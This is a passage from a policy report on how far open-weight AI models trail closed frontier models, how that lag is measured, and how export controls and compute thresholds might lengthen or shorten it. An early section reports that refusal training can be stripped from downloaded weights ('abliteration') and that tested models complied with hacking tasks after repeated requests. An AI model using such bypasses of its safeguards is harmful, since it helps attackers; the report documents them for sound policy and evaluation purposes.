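# Policies that would preserve or widen the gap between frontier and open-weight models

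## What open-weight models are and how far they trail the frontier

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, so everyone else uses the model through a service such as a chat website or a programming interface (API) that other software calls. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and for several years they have reached each level of ability some months later. Governments in the United States, the European Union and China have adopted or drafted rules that could preserve or lengthen this delay, though some of those rules might shorten it. The delay is hard to measure, and published figures range from about two months to about ten.

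### What a release gives away

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a neural network uses to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs are good, and the final values hold whatever the model has learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, that makes a file of about three terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model takes much more hardware, because the parameters have to be held in the memory of fast chips, and most people who want to run it will rent servers or buy a rack of them. Smaller open-weight models run on a home graphics card but are less capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in August 2025 that models of this size match frontier performance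 within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

Open-weight releases include less than the standard definition of open source AI requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the definition calls for. Outsiders can therefore run and modify these models but not rebuild them from scratch.

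After launch, the provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, screen requests with separate filters, ban a customer, fix a safeguard that somebody has broken, or take the whole model down. These controls work because requests pass through the provider's machines. Once the weights are public, people can run the model elsewhere. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, treats this loss of control as permanent. People copy the file, pass it on and run it on private systems that nobody else can see. A developer that regrets a release can do little more than delete the file from its own download page.

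Some safeguards are built into the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded copy refuses them too, at first. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals through further training or by editing the weights directly, a technique that its users call abliteration. Often neither step is necessary. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese company's model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that required it to build a working software exploit step by step.

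The features that make release irreversible are also the reasons people want open weights. A firm can run the model on its own machines and send no data to anyone. It can adapt the model to an unusual task and rely on it staying the same, since no provider can alter or retire it. AISI adds that some safety research, including its own, needs access to weights. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. At developers' list prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

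In the rest of this report, an "uncontrolled user" is anyone who runs a model that no provider can monitor, restrict or withdraw. The term covers both a firm with private data and a criminal group with a rented server.

### Internal frontier, public frontier, best open model

"The frontier" can mean two things, and policy discussions often conflate them. The public frontier consists of the most capable models available to customers at a given date. In November 2026 the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, with a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The internal frontier consists of the most capable models developers have, including unreleased ones. Few outsiders know where it lies, but it appears to be well ahead of the public frontier. Drawing on more than two dozen sources,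 Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released.

The best open-weight model trails both the internal and the public frontier. What uncontrolled users can do on a given day depends on that model alone, but how ready everyone else is for them depends on how long the same ability has already existed in a supervised form. For most of society, the distance from the public frontier matters most. Once a closed model is on sale, its provider sees how people misuse it, security teams can use it to test their own software, and officials can test the model itself. Rival developers can also study it and may train their own models on its outputs (distillation). The extra distance back to the internal frontier gives time only to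 the developer and those it chooses to give access.

The policies rest on the hope that if uncontrolled users always run somewhat older models, each new capability will appear first where a provider can intervene. For example, if somebody discovers that a closed model can find serious flaws in browsers, the provider can restrict that use and browser makers can fix the flaws, so that fewer remain by the time an open-weight model can find them. AISI calls this interval a preparation time for defenders. The approach could work even if open-weight models keep improving, but only if closed models get each capability first and somebody uses the interval to prepare.

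In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. Three months later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was about to become the strongest open-weight model. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the leading closed models could take full control of a target program in an average of 20 of 41 browser-engine tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Defenders therefore had some time before open-weight models caught up. But by the end of October, Epoch AI reported that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had built working one-click exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The two results aren't directly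 comparable because they involved different browsers, but they suggest that defenders have months at most.

### Who makes the leading open-weight models

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. In July 2024 the leading release was American, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By November 2025, when CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported that a growing number of Chinese firms were working at the global open-weight frontier. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai in a single busy month in spring 2026, with Google's Gemma 4 as the American entry. Alibaba's Qwen models are also among the leading open-weight models. As an example of these firms' scale, Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019, took in $105 million in 2025 and listed its shares in Hong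 Kong in January 2026.

American developers still publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. Ergo was the most capable American open-weight model at the time, but it was about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rule that binds only developers in the United States would therefore not affect the best open-weight model.

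The Chinese firms don't release the weights of every model either. Alibaba has sold some of its larger models, including Qwen3-Max, only through an API. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on October 23, 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the model was closed for those twelve days.

### How to measure the lag

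The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The usual way to measure it is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on some test, then count the time from that closed model's release to the release of the open-weight model's weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for releases from May 2024 to December 2026, using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, when Raschka was writing, so uncontrolled users then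 had a level of capability that a closed model had first offered 93 days earlier.

The second figure is larger only because 29 days had gone by. Written out,

current lag = today's date − date on which a closed model first reached the best open-weight score.

The current lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes better weights, and then it drops. Both of Raschka's figures are correct, but anyone comparing them with other people's figures needs to know which kind of lag those measure. By the same method, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release, compared with 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

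If the concern is uncontrolled users, the lag should be measured to the date the weights were released. Measuring to the day Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API would cut the lag at release to 52 days, but the company could still see and refuse requests until it released the weights.

### The published figures

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single index, which Claude Fable 5.2 now leads. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or about 7 index points. In May 2026 it put the average at four months and 8 points for the period since January. The extra month is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the May data, has an estimated score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Its confidence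 interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that extends from below GPT-5 to above every closed model in the data that came out before Kimi K2.6. Averaging over several models partly cancels such errors, and some of them probably affect open and closed models alike, but the lag of one model on one index is a rough estimate.

CAISI got twice that figure in the same month. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, on tests of hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI adapts a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

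p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and on CAISI's scale each additional 200 points of capability roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. The closed model nearest to DeepSeek's level was GPT-5, which was about eight months old by then.

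A third approach measures the lag on each benchmark separately. One 2026 analysis took 17 benchmarks and set thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. It then measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold, which gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. The analysis agrees with Raschka where the two overlap. Both match DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months, or 130 days.

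Hacking skills are measured separately, and those figures may be the most useful here because this is where governments most fear uncontrolled use. AISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI separately judged the same model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

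| Measured by | Date | What the figure covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
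| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all domains | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking skills | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

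The evidence does not seem good enough to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking overall. AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed. CAISI's chart of general ability shows American models pulling away from Chinese ones, and the 17-benchmark analysis shows the gap at its smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and growing since. These findings could all be true, because they concern different skills and different months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had one of the shortest lags at release in Raschka's series, came out after all three.

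### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag vary partly because the tests measure different things. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a set of 70 separate tasks, each covering one skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography, and it matched the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. The best known, "The Last Ones", is a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it had only a few such networks and because a model can get stuck through poor long-range planning as well as weak hacking skill. But someone who wants to attack a company needs to complete the whole chain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety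 Report*, call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system can do well at hard tasks and fail at easier ones, which would imply that no single figure describes the lag.

A benchmark's age also affects how large the gap appears. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to an era, and that using one fixed set for all models is a mistake. In CAISI's results on one mathematics competition set, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 100%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 97% and Claude Opus 4.6 92%. When every model scores near the maximum, an open-weight model's matching score is weak evidence that it has caught up with the frontier. Two indexes from the same firm can disagree for related reasons. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, while the Artificial Analysis index that Willison quotes had Kimi ahead, 55 to 53, and behind only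 Claude Opus 5.5.

A more serious problem is that developers tune their models to public tests, whether on purpose or by failing to keep the questions out of the training data. V4 Pro appeared to trail closed models by about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and by about eight on CAISI's, which CAISI had fixed before it saw any results. V4 Pro did worse against closed models on tests it was unlikely to have been trained on. It scored 44% on PortBench, a private set of software tasks, against 60% for Opus 4.6, although the two were only five points apart on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public set. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it clearly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

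Private tests may overstate the lag. Testers often use an outside hosting company so that the model's developer never sees the questions, and these companies sometimes run models badly without knowing it. Closed developers have also had some access to a few "private" test sets. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of one mathematics benchmark. But CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented itself, checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still estimated a lag of eight months. For general ability, the longer estimates therefore deserve more weight than the shorter ones, at least for the models of spring 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have changed this. Its 64-day lag comes from an index, and comparing it with CAISI's eight months will mean little until the model has been through similar private tests.

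The figures also measure different kinds of lag. Some are lags at release, some are current lags and some are averages over a period, so the sawtooth means they will disagree even when they are based on the same scores. All of them look backward, measuring the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models equal. A legislator would like to know when open-weight models will equal today's closed ones, which can't be measured yet. A level that no open-weight model has reached contributes nothing to a backward-looking average, however long the wait has been. AISI warned in July that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the April jump of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's figure from October puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of March or April, so it had at best only just matched that jump.

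All these measurements also leave out closed models that nobody outside the developer can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the best open-weight model trails the internal frontier by more than 93 days. The omission matters little as long as developers release their models at a steady pace. If Anthropic and OpenAI began to keep their strongest models in-house, as some of their staff would like, the public frontier would slow down or stop, and the measured lag would shrink even though open-weight models were improving no faster than before. Uncontrolled users would have the same models they would have had anyway, while the customers and security teams who are supposed to get each capability first would have less time with it.

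## How a rule can lengthen or shorten the delay

Each level of capability has three dates attached to it: *I*, the day a closed developer first has a model of that level in-house; *P*, the day customers can first use such a model; and *W*, the day somebody publishes weights that match it. Then

public lag = W − P

internal lag = W − I

A policy changes the delay by moving one or more of these dates, but only a change in W affects what uncontrolled users can run. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model at its level. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 thirty days sooner, the delay would have been 94 days. Defenders would have gained thirty days, but a criminal group waiting for the weights would still have got them on November 4. If a rule had instead held back Moonshot's release by thirty days, the delay would also have been 94 days, but the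 group would have had to wait until December 4.

### Which dates each policy moves

Governments can act on the open-weight release by banning it, requiring tests first or imposing a waiting period. This moves W later and leaves I and P unchanged, so both lags grow by the same number of days. The policy works quickly because it applies to models that already exist. But if a rule stops one developer, uncontrolled users wait only until another releases an equally good model. If every Chinese company stopped publishing weights, American releases would set the open frontier, and the lag at release would be closer to the 175 days of Amazon's Ergo than to the 64 days of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some well-resourced groups might not wait even that long. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that they may be able to steal weights or buy access through intermediaries.

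A policy can also make open-weight models take longer to build by limiting access to chips, cloud computing or other inputs. This also moves W later and increases both lags, but only for models that developers have not finished training. Many open-weight developers already have far less computing power (compute) than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger.

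Distillation helps a developer with little compute keep up. In an early example from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using about 3% of BERT's training compute. American AI companies want Washington to regulate Chinese distillation of their models, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). A rule that stopped this distillation would move W later and lengthen both lags. The size of the effect would depend on how much of the open-weight models' ability comes from distillation.

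Policies aimed at closed models have less obvious effects. If W doesn't change, a government that speeds up closed releases moves P earlier and lengthens the public lag, while one that delays them, for instance by requiring long tests, moves P later and shortens it. The internal lag stays the same in both cases. But W may well change too, because outsiders can't normally distil a model before it is on sale. If an open-weight developer relied entirely on distillation, delaying P by a month would also delay W by a month, leaving the public lag unchanged and adding a month to the internal lag. If the developer copied nothing, the public lag would shrink by the whole month. Real developers presumably fall somewhere between these cases.

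Delaying sales doesn't stop developers from using their unreleased models to build better ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. A rule that restricted sales but not internal use could therefore shrink open-weight models' lag behind the models on sale while increasing their lag behind the models developers use internally.

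A limit on training moves both I and P later. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss reflects how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached some milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports work on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan is concerned about AI that improves itself without human oversight, and any change in the open-weight lag would be a side effect. If only closed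 developers observed such limits, both lags would shrink, and a long enough pause would let open-weight developers reach the frontier.

| Policy | Date it moves | Public lag | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back open-weight releases | W later | Longer | Longer |
| Slow the makers of open-weight models | W later | Longer | Longer |
| Block distillation | W later | Longer | Longer |
| Speed up closed releases | P earlier | Longer, less any help to copiers | Same, or shorter if copying starts sooner |
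| Delay closed releases | P later | Shorter, unless copiers wait too | Same, or longer if copying starts later |
| Slow closed training | I and P later | Shorter | Shorter |

### The access effect and the performance effect

Even with no policy at all, training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this spreads capabilities without necessarily letting the followers catch up. Chips do more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. If a developer spends *i* dollars on compute, the hardware turns the money into f*ₕ*(i) operations and the algorithm turns the operations into performance:

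p = f*ₐ*(f*ₕ*(i))

Both functions rise over time. As they do, a fixed level of performance takes less spending to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed amount of spending also buys better performance, for the largest developers as well as the small ones, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, a developer with $5 could therefore match the 2017 result, and one with $1,000 could aim for a better one.

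In their illustration, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with capability X. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to train one, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large developer has reached capabilities that neither of the others can.

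The illustration assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only models they train themselves. Dropping the first two assumptions favours the leaders. Their budgets have grown quickly, from about $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million at most for GPT-4 in 2023. They also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's published study of the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A law that forced laboratories to publish their training methods would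 shorten the open-weight lag, even if its purpose was safety.

The third assumption fails whenever a developer publishes weights. Someone with a rented server can then run a model that cost millions to train, without waiting for the access effect to lower that cost. The models available to uncontrolled users therefore depend on the best-resourced developer that still publishes weights, and the access effect matters to these users mostly by changing what that developer can train on its budget.

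The leaders can also lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth little and everyone else can catch up. The same might happen with a dangerous capability if an existing model is good enough for an attack and a better one adds nothing.

A simple extension of this model suggests what a limit on inputs could achieve. Suppose the leader always has *k* times as much training compute as the best open-weight developer, both budgets grow by a factor *s* each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g*. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

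lag in years = ln k / ln(g × s)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. With k = 10, s = 5 and g = 3, the lag is about ten months. With g = 10, it is about seven. A rule that halved an open-weight developer's compute would add only about three months in the first case and two in the second, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio.

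The formula is crude because distillation makes the lag shorter than it predicts and unequal efficiency gains make it longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many of the measured gains depend on the size of the training run. In its experiments, a modern architecture was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues at much larger scales, a developer with a tenth of the compute benefits less from the same invention.

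### How a fixed threshold goes stale

Falling compute needs also undermine rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / g*ᵗ*

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. With g = 3 that is 2.1 years, so a capability that took 10^26 operations when a legislature set its threshold at that number would take 10^25 about two years later. The rule would still cover the original model but not an equally capable one trained with the smaller amount. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, from a 2024 study, and concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute to detect training to a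 given level of capability.

That rate is probably too low now. Epoch AI's early 2026 article "The least understood driver of AI progress" gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train could be matched with 10^25 one year later and 10^24 after two.

Other estimates vary widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models. If the two multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year, but the experiment covered only pretraining, on runs of up to 10^19 operations. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, using only the models that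 reached each capability level with the least compute so far. This may be the more relevant quantity for a threshold, since a rule fails as soon as one efficient developer gets under the threshold. But the estimate depends on subjective weights for the capability levels.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | 10^26 becomes 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Patel and Han, small-scale pretraining | 3.6 years |
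| 2× | Epoch AI, low end of interval | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2024 study | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end of interval | 7 months |
| 60× | MIRI, catch-up progress | 7 months |

Even these figures may be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, so this result doesn't give a new value for *g*, and OpenAI's methods may take a while to reach anyone else. Still, the result makes a threefold rate hard to defend as a planning assumption.

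The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations already misses a model that is more capable than one it covers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and it scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 and scores 148. GPT-5 scores 150 and took about eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though that estimate is speculative.

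Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, though it doesn't change how many operations a model needs. A threshold fixed at that number therefore covers more companies over time, including some whose models are far from the frontier. It also misses efficient developers who train models just as capable as those with fewer operations. Lowering the threshold would cover the efficient developers, but also more of the companies far from the frontier.

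### Relative thresholds

A legislature can instead set the threshold relative to other models. A rule might apply to the ten most capable models in the world, or to any model stronger than the best open-weight model. Efficiency gains don't weaken this kind of threshold, because they improve the comparison models too.

The length of the delay depends on what other developers release. Under a top-ten rule, a model that ranks eighth when finished leaves the list once three better models have appeared. If one appears each month, the rule delays the release of the weights by three months; if one appears each week, the delay is three weeks. If closed developers kept their best models in-house, the list would change more slowly and the delay would grow, unless the regulator counted internal models. If the threshold were set at the level of the best published weights, one strong release in a country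 without the rule would let every other developer publish up to that level.

A relative threshold is also not tied to any particular danger. A model that can help somebody make a weapon would no longer be covered if it fell from tenth place to eleventh, even though it would be just as dangerous. The rule would also cover the top ten in a year when all ten were harmless. Ranking models requires choosing between indexes that disagree, and developers learn a model's rank only by testing it, whereas they can estimate training compute before they begin. A fixed threshold seems better suited to deciding whom to inspect, and a relative one to keeping open-weight models some distance behind, provided all the countries that matter apply it.

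### What a few months are worth

To see how much capability a lag represents, one can convert it into the length of task that a model can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. A model that trails by *L* months would then have a horizon shorter by a factor of

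2^(L / 3.6)

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026, which gives a factor of about 2.2. If a closed model had a horizon of 27 hours, the open-weight model's would be about 12.5 hours. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A seven-month lag gives a factor of about 3.85 and a horizon of about 7 hours.

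These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any open-weight model. They depend on the assumption that a lag measured on a general index carries over to long software tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the tasks are well specified and mostly about software, and that models do worse on messier work.

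The ratios are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would put the seven-month factor between about 3.4 and 4.5. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours might be 12 or 62. Equal ratios also needn't be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

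Still, the conversion shows why a lag measured in months can mislead. If the doubling time were twice as long, a four-month lag would correspond to a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.2. When progress speeds up, open-weight models can fall further behind in capability even if the lag in months stays the same.

### Why a constant lag prevents nothing

With a constant lag *L*, uncontrolled users get every capability, however dangerous, *L* days after closed models reach it, as long as open-weight developers keep publishing. In the illustrative figures, a four-month lag means that uncontrolled users get a 27-hour model four months after the first customers do. A policy that lengthened the lag to seven months would postpone each later capability by three months, but new ones would then arrive as often as before.

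To deny uncontrolled users a capability permanently, the lag for that capability would have to grow by a day every day. In practice, developers everywhere would have to stop releasing open-weight models above that capability level.

A rule that slowed open-weight progress, rather than just delaying it, would make the lag grow over time. If closed models doubled their time horizon every 3.6 months and open-weight models took 7.2, the lag would grow by six months a year. Open-weight models would still reach each capability, but after a longer wait than for the one before. Limits on inputs would have to be severe to have this effect. If the leaders' compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency improved tenfold, as in the earlier figures, open-weight developers' compute would have to shrink by about 30% a year.

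A delay is useful if somebody can use it to reduce the risk. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. In that period, they write, governments can restrict other things an attack requires, and developers can build defences with their stronger models. The researchers doubt that this will work for every capability. In biotechnology, for instance, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They advise governments to have ways of restricting the spread of such capabilities ready before the capabilities appear.

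## The United States diffusion rule of 2025

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on the weights of the largest closed AI models and exempted every model whose weights were public. The exemption matched advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department. President Biden had called for a study of open weights in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and NTIA published it on July 30, 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

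NTIA judged these models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a textbook and a closed chatbot both explain how to culture a bacterium, an open-weight model that explains it equally well adds little risk. By this standard, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act if the risk grew. Marginal risk depends partly on the open-weight lag, because a release that repeats what closed models have offered for months adds less risk than one that introduces a new capability, though it still reaches users the developer can't control.

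### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also controlled model weights, under number 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, which covers the goods, software and technology that may need an export licence.

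Classification 4E091 covered the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. BIS used training compute as a proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It chose 10^26 because copies of smaller models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

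Exporting such weights to any destination required a licence. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It would normally refuse applications for all other destinations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that companies based in partner countries also received the favourable treatment when they operated elsewhere.

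BIS then exempted most of these companies from applying for a licence. Under a licence exception, a company based in the United States or a partner country could receive the weights at home or at its sites in other countries, except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy, the weights at those other sites had to be in a facility that met listed security requirements. An American developer could therefore keep a copy of its model on its own secure servers in Brazil, but it needed a licence to give the same file to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would probably have refused one.

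The bank could still use the model through an API, because BIS placed no new restrictions on API access. This followed BIS's long-standing position that foreigners could use software on an American server without it counting as an export, as long as they could not download the software or receive its code, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if the technology never leaves the building, but BIS waived the licence requirement in such cases for employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country.

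### Models trained abroad or for foreign owners

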